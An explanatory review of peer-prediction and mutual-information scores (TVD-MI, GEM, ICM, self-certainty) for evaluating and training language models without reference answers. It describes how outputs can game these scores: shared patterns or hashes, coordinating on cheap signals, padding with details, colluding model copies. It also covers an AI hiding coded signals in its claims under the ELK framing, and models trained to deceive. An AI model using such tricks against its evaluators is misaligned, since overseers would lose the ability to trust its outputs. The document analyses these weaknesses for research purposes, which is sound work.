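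The version of TVD-MI that splits peer answers into claims partly protects against this. It subtracts the support the candidate gives to claims about a different paper, so a complaint that fits both papers should add little to the score.

### Patterns that many outputs share

Robertson and Koyejo tested four mechanical changes on summaries of Reddit anecdotes. They switched letters between upper and lower case at regular intervals, added a row of Xs, or inserted hashes in two different ways. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and the same text always gives the same hash.

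These changes raised TVD-MI scores by 0.03 to 0.11. They also made it harder to tell good summaries from bad ones:

| Measure | Effect size before | Average change | AUC before | Average AUC after | Lowest AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 7.23 | −1.48 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama token probabilities | 2.52 | −2.05 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPPM | 3.76 | −0.19 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
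| Judge with source | 2.70 | −0.77 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Which method is most robust depends on how robustness is measured. GPPM's effect size fell least, but TVD-MI's was still the largest after the changes, and its AUC stayed above 0.70 throughout. The judge's AUC fell about as much as TVD-MI's on average, so most of TVD-MI's lead over the judge existed before the changes. The measure based on Llama's token probabilities did worst. Its effect size fell from 2.5 to −0.9 when the researchers inserted codes at regular intervals, meaning that it scored the bad summaries higher on average.

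Robertson and Koyejo present these results as support for their theorem about sample sizes. But that theorem is about lower bounds based on counting how often reports recur, and none of these measures is computed that way. Robertson and Koyejo also appear to have changed every summary, good and bad. This tests whether a measure still works on oddly formatted text, but it doesn't show whether a dishonest writer could gain by adding a pattern.

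TVD-MI partly resists gaming by a pattern that appears in every output. If every summary ends in a row of Xs, an evaluator that treats the Xs as a sign of a shared source will do the same for shuffled pairs, which cancels the gain. A code that writers compute from the article is harder to counter, because it matches in real pairs and differs in shuffled ones. GEM's rewriting step should delete such a code, but not one hidden in the opinions themselves, such as always praising the clarity of papers with an even number of pages.

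### Agreeing on something easy to see

Suppose two reviewers accept every paper whose title begins with a letter from A to M and reject the rest. Their verdicts always match. If half the titles begin with those letters, the verdicts are also evenly split between accept and reject, so TVD-MI is 0.50 and Shannon information is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.30 and 0.19 for the honest reviewers.

Reviewers could get the same scores by following a shared series of coin tosses. But the title is part of the paper, so these reviewers' verdicts are still independent once the paper is fixed, as the theorems require. The theorems rule out gaining by distorting an observation, but not by choosing to observe something else, as these reviewers have done.

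In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue that this problem is unavoidable if payments depend only on what people report. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but its length and formatting are visible at a glance. Earlier guarantees that honesty pays best had assumed that each person makes only one observation per essay.

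Their proof considers payment systems that have no advance knowledge of how people's observations are related, and so have only the reports to go on. If such a system pays more for one pattern of agreement than for another, the easy observation may happen to have the better-paid pattern. Even if the easy and careful observations have the same pattern, everyone is better off with the easy one because it takes less effort. For any such system, there are therefore situations in which everyone would prefer that nobody made the careful observation.

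It is less clear whether people do this in practice. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative reports.

### Removing credit for cheap information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, accept that this problem exists and show that its effects can be worse than wasted effort. In their example, evaluators can judge an essay's quality, its writing or its length. Each evaluator is right about quality 70% of the time, about writing 90% of the time, and about length every time. Good essays are usually well written, but length is unrelated to quality. The table shows how much information two evaluators' reports would share, as measured by TVD-MI, first in total and then after the payment system accounts for the essay's true writing quality and length.

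| What both evaluators report | How often they agree | TVD-MI | TVD-MI beyond writing and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Length | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The least useful report scores highest in the third column and zero in the last. The last column uses conditional mutual information, which measures what two reports share beyond something already known. The same correction would work on the reviewers who follow titles. Once the payment system accounts for the title and their rule, their verdicts add no information, while honest verdicts that don't depend on the title keep their full score.

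Kong and Schoenebeck identify low-effort information by asking people to report it, assuming that people who know more can also predict what people who know less will say. Asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects to be compared with non-experts may say Florida too. Their method lets the expert report both answers and gives an extra reward for the information in "Maine" that "Florida" doesn't provide. One version requires specifying in advance which kinds of information take little effort to get, while another infers this from a large number of tasks.

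Schoenebeck and Yu, in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), call conditional mutual information a partial solution. GEM-S shows why it is only partial for texts. Even with the abstract in both prompts, reviewers could coordinate on something outside it, such as the number of references. The evaluator model would also need information about the rule reviewers use. A model that has the title in its prompt but no information about the A-to-M rule can't predict a peer's verdict from the title, so a matching verdict still earns credit.

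Putting the whole paper in both prompts would cover every possible signal, but it would also remove the credit for honest work. Honest reviews are independent given the paper, so once an ideal evaluator had taken the whole paper into account, one review would not help predict the other. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of a paper count as information that can be picked up with little effort.

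### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues prefer to compare some of the reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. The students don't know which reports the assistant will check. For the rest, the teacher can either use peer prediction or pay everyone a flat amount. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, none of the existing peer prediction methods they examined requires fewer checks than the flat payment, even though peer prediction uses more information.

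For example, suppose reviewers are scored on how much more often their verdicts match the trusted evaluator's than they would on unrelated papers. An honest reviewer agrees with the trusted evaluator on 80% of papers and scores 0.30 on average. A reviewer who judges papers by their titles scores zero when checked against the trusted evaluator. Reading a paper takes effort equivalent to 0.10 points.

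If reviewers receive a flat payment for unchecked papers, reading a paper pays off when the probability p that it will be checked satisfies 0.30p ≥ 0.10. Checking a third of the papers is therefore enough to make reading worthwhile, whatever the other reviewers do.

When peer prediction is used to score unchecked papers, honest reviewers earn 0.30 per paper whether or not the assistant checks it, or 0.20 after subtracting effort. If everyone goes by the titles instead, they earn nothing on checked papers but 0.50 on unchecked ones. If the assistant checks a fraction p of the papers, reviewers as a group do at least as well by being honest only when 0.20 ≥ 0.50(1 − p), which requires checking at least 60% of the papers.

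Larger payments widen this gap. If every payment is ten times as large, effort matters a tenth as much. The flat payment then needs checks on only 3.3% of papers, while peer prediction still needs them on 42%, because its larger payments also increase the reward for following titles.

Gao and colleagues report that a system with spot checks and flat payments worked well in a large class over three years. But the method depends on how careful the trusted evaluator is. If the evaluator also skims for grammar, the checks reward skimming. Kong and Schoenebeck object that checks are expensive, and impossible for personal opinions, such as what someone thought of their visit to a restaurant.

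Spot checks also require some of the human labels or reference answers that these measures were supposed to replace. A laboratory comparing language models could mix in questions with known answers, provided the models can't tell them apart from the others.

### Packing in details

A writer can also go back to the source and add as many specific details as possible, whether or not a reader would want them. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test this, and the data processing inequality doesn't cover it.

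Suppose a paper contains 100 details that a reviewer might mention, and a peer mentions five of them at random. The evaluator recognises two reviews as being of the same paper if they share at least one detail, and reviews of different papers never share any. A review with five random details overlaps with the peer's 23% of the time, so its TVD-MI estimate is 0.23. A review that lists 50 details overlaps 97% of the time and scores 0.97, though it may do little more than list what is in the paper.

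TVD-MI can't exceed 1, which limits how much an inventory can gain, but the inventory could still rank first. Robertson and Koyejo suggest restrictions suited to the task, better evaluator prompts or models, and separate checks on quality. A length limit is the simplest restriction. Their experiments limited summaries to 150 tokens, which left little room for padding, but allowed reviews up to 2,000 tokens.

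GEM's rewriting step makes gaming harder by dropping descriptions of the paper under review. A reviewer can still game the judgments that remain by listing 50 criticisms in the hope that a peer made some of them.

Qiu and colleagues' method may encourage long answers in another way. As published, their algorithm pairs every answer with itself as well as with the other participants' answers. An evaluator that has just read an answer can predict nearly every word of it, so a long answer could get more of its score from being paired with itself than from being paired with the others. Skipping the self-pairs removes the problem.

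Hedging is harder when the judge has a reference answer. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested models that compare responses with a known correct answer. In one attack, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B gave several answers whenever they were unsure. Attacks lowered the average score in every test except when the small Gemma 2 2B matched answers on one set of science questions.

### Colluding models

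Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several participants deceive at once. They ran four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and told one, two or three of them to give false answers.

With Mistral 7B as the evaluator, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were.

With SmolLM 360M, a much smaller evaluator, the honest copies still won when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The study also tested whether a single copy would have scored better by switching from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same. With this evaluator, honesty was the better choice overall, even when most of the copies were deceptive.

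These copies had similar instructions to deceive, but the experiment didn't have them agree on a particular lie. Participants who do agree may not need to be half the group to score as well as the honest ones. Suppose ten reviewers are each scored by the average of their TVD-MI with the other nine. Some agree to base their reviews on the paper's title without reading further. Each pair of title-followers shares 0.50, each pair of honest reviewers shares 0.30, and each mixed pair shares nothing. Four title-followers then score the same as the six honest reviewers, since 3 × 0.50 = 5 × 0.30, and they save the effort of reading. If one of the honest reviewers joined them, the title-followers would score higher than the remaining five.

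Models may be able to coordinate without arranging it first. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found in *More than Independent* that copies of one model can do this, and that coordination is stronger in larger groups and weaker in groups that mix different models.

An evaluator can prevent collusion by choosing peers whom the candidates can't influence. The GEM experiments did this by comparing models with existing human reviews. If the peer answers come from models instead, adding answers from trusted people would help only if those answers made up a large enough share of the total, since even a 60% honest majority gains no advantage in the example above.

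## Can an output share much information and still be false or useless?

Even if nobody games the scores, an answer can share a lot of information with its peers and still be wrong or unhelpful. Shannon's theory deals only with measuring information. In 1949, Warren Weaver, who helped to popularise the theory, separated this measurement from questions about the information's meaning and truth, and from questions about its effect on people's behaviour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Semantic Conceptions of Information*).

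### Mistakes that every peer makes

A shared misconception raises a score in the same way as shared knowledge. Suppose the deadline for a tax appeal is 15 days, but most models answer 30. The evaluator model assigns a 5% probability to the peer answering "30 days" before it reads the candidate's answer, and 85% after reading that the candidate says 30. If the peer does say 30, the candidate gains ln 17, or 2.8 nats, the same as it would if 30 were correct.

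*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would almost always have been right. A few of the hardest questions were ambiguous or flawed, so some of the shared errors may be due to the test.

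Agreement may be a better sign of correctness in mathematics, where there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solve the same problems separately. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question, all four gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time.

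Liu also derives a formula for how often this should happen with M models:

$$P(\text{all give the same wrong answer})=s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model's wrong answer is the most tempting one. Suppose four models are each right 90% of the time and s is 0.8. If their errors are independent, they will all give the same wrong answer on about 0.004% of questions. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 1.2%, about 300 times as high.

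All four models gave the same wrong answer on 4.0% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and on 3.0% of the science questions in GPQA. These results don't fully fit Liu's conclusion that shared errors are rare in mathematics and more common in science. The panel also got only 37% of the GPQA questions right, far below what such models usually achieve, so the way the study collected or graded answers may have affected these figures.

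An honest answer can still be false if it repeats a shared misconception. The simpler of the two theorems by Qiu and colleagues assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and those beliefs can include the misconception. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. They trained a detector to find these shared errors from the models' internal activity, but the training required labels. The detector's AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on and only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

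### A correct answer that nobody else finds

Suppose only one reviewer notices a fatal gap in a proof. Their review raises the evaluator model's probability that a peer's review mentions such a gap from 5% to 40%. When the peer doesn't mention it, the reviewer's score falls by ln(0.95/0.60), or 0.46 nats, even though the remark may be the most valuable one in either review. With these probabilities, the remark raises the reviewer's average score only if more than 18% of peers also mention the gap.

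TVD-MI penalises an unusual remark less, because the evaluator model can still recognise the paper from everything else the two reviews have in common. Robertson and Koyejo say that minority views might not score lower than majority ones. But the unusual remark doesn't raise the reviewer's score either.

Something similar happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that such a key underestimates models that are more accurate than the one that produced it, because their correct answers count as wrong wherever the key is wrong. It overestimates less accurate models that share its mistakes.

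It is hard to tell how often only one model has learned the answer. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but random guessing by 15 models would give 98.7%. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models' combined knowledge covers almost everything on the test. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling, which was probably too recent for some models' training data. That model may have learned about the ruling in training, or it may have guessed.

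### False details in a faithful text

Robertson and Koyejo's scores for individual kinds of text show which faults TVD-MI detects. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts in the table except the human ones. The judge's scores come from comparing each output with the others, so only their ranking can be compared with TVD-MI's.

| Text | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
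| **News summaries** | | | |
| Faithful | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| Written by people | 0.636 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| Conspiracy hints added | 0.623 | 0.703 | 0.777 |
| Low effort | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.370 |
| Facts altered | 0.371 | 0.324 | 0.672 |
| **Peer reviews** | | | |
| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |
| Results altered | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| Written by people | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
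| Method misrepresented | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |

TVD-MI did well on news summaries with altered facts. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to change details such as numbers, places and outcomes while keeping the story plausible. These summaries scored 0.371, about half the score of faithful ones. The judge without the article was much worse at detecting the changes and gave them 0.672.

In peer reviews, altering the experimental results lowered the TVD-MI score only slightly, from 0.901 for faithful reviews to 0.893. Reviews with false results still scored higher than real human reviews, which scored 0.818. The judge that was given the source separated the altered reviews from the faithful ones more clearly (0.565 against 0.698), but it also ranked the human reviews last.

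Text length could explain why altering facts matters so much more in news summaries than in reviews. Suppose each correct detail has a 20% chance of also appearing in the peer's text, and one match is enough to recognise the source. A summary with four correct details is recognisable 59% of the time, but changing three of them lowers that to 20%. A review with 20 correct details is recognisable 98.8% of the time, and changing two of them lowers that only to 98.2%. Those two changes could still mislead a reader about whether the method works.

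False additions are harder to detect than false replacements. GPT-4o-mini wrote the conspiracy summaries by adding hints of a hidden agenda that weren't in the article. They scored 0.623, almost the same as the human summaries' 0.636. The data processing inequality allows this because adding an invented sentence to an otherwise intact summary keeps all the original information, so the true mutual information with a peer's summary doesn't have to fall.

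A small error can ruin a legal answer too. Manrique and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check 5,140 legal citations in the models' written answers. Only 53.2% were correct, while 45.2% cited a real rule that didn't support the claim and 1.6% cited a rule that doesn't exist. A wrong article number is a few characters long, and the rest of the answer could still closely match a peer's. They also scored each answer's relevance to its question. Every model averaged between 0.73 and 0.82, but the correlation between relevance and correctness across 11,055 answers was 0.08, so sharing a topic with a good answer is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

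### Tact, safety and brevity

Some qualities matter to readers but add little or no shared information. If two reviews make the same criticisms, one kindly and the other with insults, GEM's rewriting step should turn them into nearly identical lists, so the reviews would get about the same score. This helps prevent a polished style from inflating scores, but it also removes any reward for tact.

Safe answers can score badly. Suppose people ask several chatbots for instructions to make various poisons, and every chatbot replies, "I can't help with that." The replies are the same for every poison, so the evaluator model can't distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and TVD-MI is zero. If the chatbots gave detailed instructions instead, their answers would share specific ingredients and steps and score much higher.

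Brevity can also lower an output's score. The human news summaries in Robertson and Koyejo's experiment averaged 43 words, while GPT-4o-mini's faithful summaries averaged 106. Someone who wants only the main point may prefer the shorter version, but it has fewer details for an evaluator model to match. They report only weak correlations (below 0.4) between length and their scores, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

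The LLM judges rated the human summaries lowest of the five kinds, whether or not they could see the article. Their prompt told them to ignore length but also to consider depth and level of detail. TVD-MI came closer to a sensible ranking here, because it put the human summaries slightly above the conspiracy ones, while both judges put them far below.

### What observers would believe

A related worry comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get AI systems to report what they know even when people can't check it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. If a thief steals the diamond and fakes the camera feed, the owners will still see the diamond on camera.

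An honest system would tell them the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call this system a direct translator, because it translates what it knows into terms people understand. Another system, the human simulator, says what a person watching the feed would believe, which is that the diamond is safe. The two systems give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases won't distinguish them. If people mislabel some training examples, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistakes.

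Peers can take the place of the owners. Suppose thieves steal the diamond in 10% of cases and fake the feed in half of those. Peers who see only the feed report a theft in 5% of cases. The table shows how much information three candidates share with these peers:

| What the candidate reports | Shannon information (nats) | TVD-MI |
|---|---|---|
| What the feed shows | 0.20 | 0.095 |
| Whether the diamond is really gone | 0.13 | 0.090 |
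| Both | 0.20 | 0.095 |

The candidate who reports only the truth scores lowest. A candidate who also describes the feed can make up the difference, but still gets nothing for knowing about the fake. This follows from the data processing inequality. If the peers' reports Y depend only on the feed V, apart from independent errors, then every candidate's report X satisfies

$$I(X;Y)\le I(V;Y)$$

Knowledge that peers don't have therefore can't raise the maximum score. The honesty guarantee still holds in the sense that a candidate can't raise its score by garbling what it has already decided to report. But a candidate that can see both the feed and the diamond has to choose which to report on, and reporting on the feed scores higher.

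*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a training method that depends only on how a system behaves can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The system may instead learn to give answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. Shared-information scores depend only on what models write, so using them as feedback wouldn't avoid this limit.

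A popular suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's competition on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was to reward a system when its answers help another AI system with some task, such as predicting the first system's internal activity. This is similar to rewarding answers that help to predict a peer's. *ELK prize results* explains that this could fail because the answers could carry information in their phrasing, or in false claims about things that people can't check. For instance, the first system might use "the thief wore gloves" to signal that the camera is broken, whether or not the thief wore gloves.

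An answer that hides information in a code is informative to a system that has learned the code, but it misleads a person who takes it literally. GEM's rewriting step could remove a code hidden in the phrasing, but not one hidden in the claims. The Alignment Research Center considers it an additional pessimistic assumption that a system could efficiently hide a code in its claims while keeping all its answers consistent.

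### Apparent Shannon information

If true outcomes are available, it is possible to penalise misleading answers. Sewell (2024), in *Assessment of the quality of a prediction*, argues that true mutual information is unsuitable for judging predictions. Someone who always predicts the wrong side of a fair coin provides one bit of information per toss, as much as someone who is always right. A gambler who knows this can bet the other way, but anyone who trusts the predictions will lose every time. Mutual information also fails to penalise reviewers who swap "accept" and "reject".

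Sewell recommends apparent Shannon information, which takes predictions at face value:

$$J=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{Q_y(x)}{P(x)}\right]$$

Here x is the true outcome and P(x) is its probability before the prediction. Q_y(x) is the probability the forecaster gives x after seeing the evidence y. In ordinary mutual information, the numerator is the true probability of x given y.

Suppose a forecaster predicts coin tosses with 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. The predictions contain 0.02 nats of true information, because 60% is better than chance. Their apparent information is

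$$0.6\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=-0.29$$

The negative value means people would do better to ignore the forecaster than to trust the stated confidence. If the forecaster instead claimed 60% confidence, the apparent information would be 0.02 nats, equal to the true information, which is the highest it can be.

Sewell also explains the measure through betting. A forecaster's money is multiplied by Q_y(x)/P(x) after each outcome. A correct prediction at 90% confidence multiplies it by 1.8, and a wrong one by 0.2. After six correct predictions and four wrong ones, about 5% of the original money is left.

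Apart from a constant multiplier, this is the only measure that gives zero for repeating the prior probabilities, gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. A few confident mistakes can dominate the average, so an estimate from a small set of outcomes may be unreliable. A prediction made with complete certainty scores minus infinity if it is wrong, so the measure is unsuitable for comparing imperfect systems that give single answers without probabilities.

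GEM uses almost the same formula, with a peer's answer in place of the true outcome. In Sewell's terms, it measures the apparent information about the peer's answer, relative to an earlier forecast. GEM can therefore penalise a candidate who misleads the evaluator about what the peer wrote. To penalise a candidate for being wrong about the world, the evaluator would need the true outcome instead, which is a reference answer.

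### A signal to use alongside judgment

Robertson and Koyejo accept much of this criticism. They write that their method measures "information shared with peers, not correctness", and they don't recommend ranking outputs by TVD-MI alone. They present it mainly as a sign of whether an output preserves information, to use alongside expert judgment.

They argue for using TVD-MI because distorting a report often both removes information and makes the report worse. They acknowledge that either can happen without the other, so they treat the links they found between TVD-MI and quality as evidence about the kinds of text they tested.

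This is a reasonable defence of using TVD-MI for screening. A low score for a news summary could prompt an editor to check for missing or altered facts. A high score for a review is a weaker reason to trust it, because reviews with false results scored almost as high as faithful ones. Someone still has to compare the review's claims with the paper, much as the legal team in the Colombian study looked up each rule cited in the answers they checked.

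## What happens when a model is trained on such a score?

Unlike screening with a score, training on it changes the model's outputs, because the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the evaluator overrates a kind of answer that the model almost never gives, the error barely affects an evaluation, but training can make such answers common.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the ideal result of a common form of reinforcement learning. The training raises the average reward r but penalises drift from the original model, so the probability of an answer y becomes

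$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here π₀(y) is the answer's original probability, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score and gets a reward 5 higher than the others, which all get the same reward, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 96%.

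A model has to produce such an answer before training can reinforce it, so a long run in which the model keeps writing new answers is a harder test of a score than a short run on a fixed set of answers.

### Reversing training in deception

Qiu and colleagues tried peer prediction as a training signal. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To reverse this, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. They used SmolLM 135M to score each answer by how much it helped predict the others, then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. Finally, they trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair (here, the higher-scoring one) more likely relative to the other.

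Training on pairs ranked by SmolLM's scores recovered most of the lost accuracy without an answer key. Ranking the pairs with an LLM judge worked less well, even when the judge was Mistral 7B, about 50 times the size of SmolLM. The result is surprising because scores from such a small evaluator had only weakly tracked the correctness of individual answers. A weak signal can add up over 120,000 pairs if its errors are not all in the same direction.

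Qiu and colleagues conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure, but this experiment applied little of it. They collected and scored the answers before training began, so the model couldn't try new kinds of answers and learn which ones fooled the evaluator. Three of the four copies were honest, so favouring typical answers would also have helped. The model could also give the correct answers before the deception training, and the same peer prediction training hardly changed an ordinary Llama. The experiment is good evidence that these scores can restore accuracy a model has recently lost, but it can't show whether they would improve an already honest model or hold up over prolonged training.

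### Labels that predict one another

Another approach is to have a model label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for true-or-false labels that predict one another and don't contradict. It scores a set of labels D as

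$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i, D_{-i})-C(D)$$

Here y_i is the label of claim x_i, and D₋ᵢ is all the other labelled claims, which the prompt includes as examples. C(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled "true". The constant α sets the weight of the first term.

The first term of ICM's score resembles GPPM, with the other labels as peer answers. Like GPPM, it lacks the baseline that GEM subtracts. If every label is "true", each one is easy to predict from the rest, although together they contain no information. The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this. Without it, ICM almost always gave every claim the same label on the Alpaca dataset, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

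The search works as follows:

1. Choose a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another claim, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label with the highest probability given all the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

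Accepting some changes for the worse helps the search escape early mistakes. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at the start and a 21% chance by the thousandth step.

For example, suppose "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" are both randomly labeled true. The search then reaches "5 + 5 = 10", which can't be true if "5 + 5 = 8" is. Calling 10 right and 8 wrong fits better with "3 + 4 = 7" being true, so the search changes the label on "5 + 5 = 8" to false. Once the search is done, the developer trains the model on the finished labels in the usual way.

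### ICM and human labels

Wen and colleagues trained or prompted Llama 3.1 models with labels from different sources and measured their accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Answer key or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
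| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Only the Alpaca row compares ICM with ordinary human labels; the other rows compare it with an answer key. Each Alpaca label came from one person, and the test standard was the majority view of four people. On the blog task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM elicited an ability that training on their labels could not have produced.

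ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels are ones the model was already inclined to make, and training on the labels would reinforce those errors.

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to train a reward model, and used its scores to train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning. They did the same with Anthropic's own human labels. In the first version of the paper, they report that the ICM reward model was right on 75.0% of RewardBench, a standard test, and the human-label reward model on 72.2%. The ICM assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised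 assistant.

The later version, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, is less favourable to ICM. The two assistants performed about equally overall, with ICM ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. With 5,000 examples, human labels produced the better Sonnet reward model. That model reached 66% on two difficult parts of RewardBench, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance. In both versions, one of Anthropic's production reward models judged the assistants. People also wrote the description of a good response, and Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to check how a model interprets it.

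### When the wanted concept isn't the obvious one

ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, with no hint of this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Any method without labels would have failed for the same reason.

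The wanted concept may be too easy to find in the standard datasets. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) came close to ICM's results with much simpler methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example scored less than one percentage point below prompts with correct labels.

They also found a possible leak in TruthfulQA. The rule about contradictions used the answer key to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. If three answers were all false, recognising one as false revealed that the other two were false too.

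Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM even with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. They would have needed the correct labels to know when to stop. They didn't test ICM on larger datasets, but their simpler methods mostly didn't benefit from more data. With more than ten times as many examples, training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points, while some of the simpler methods fell to between 50% and 55%.

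A more serious problem arises when another concept is more salient than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples. They also tested several methods that read a model's internal activity.

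In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the task was to identify which statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These methods settled on a consistent pattern that had little to do with the question.

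Canavan and colleagues also used examples that were at least 99% safe to train methods for detecting malicious computer commands. No method that relied on those examples had an AUC above 0.75, while a method that learned from labels on a much easier task reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model. When the data mixed maths problems with political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. These datasets are partly artificial, but the failures would be hard to notice in real use, where nobody has labels to check the results against.

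### Rewards for certainty and agreement

Some training methods reward a model for being sure of its own answers. Models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar questions, so confidence can be a rough sign of correctness. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which uses a reward called self-certainty:

$$\mathrm{SC}(y)=-\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{v\in V}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_k(v)\bigr)$$

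V is the set of all possible tokens, n is the length of the answer, and p_k(v) is the probability the model gives token v at position k. The score measures how far these probabilities are from being equal for all tokens.

Suppose there are only four possible tokens. Equal probabilities score 0. Giving one token 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.43, and giving one token 97% and the others 1% each scores 2.08. The score is the same whether or not the favoured token is correct. A similar reward, based on low entropy, is also highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token.

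Majority agreement is closer to the measures of shared information. The model answers a question many times, and each run is rewarded if it matches the most common answer. The runs act as one another's peers, but the method has no equivalent of TVD-MI's shuffled pairs, so a model that answered "7" to every maths problem would get the full reward even though its TVD-MI would be zero.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on 7,500 maths problems with three different rewards:

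| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority agreement | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

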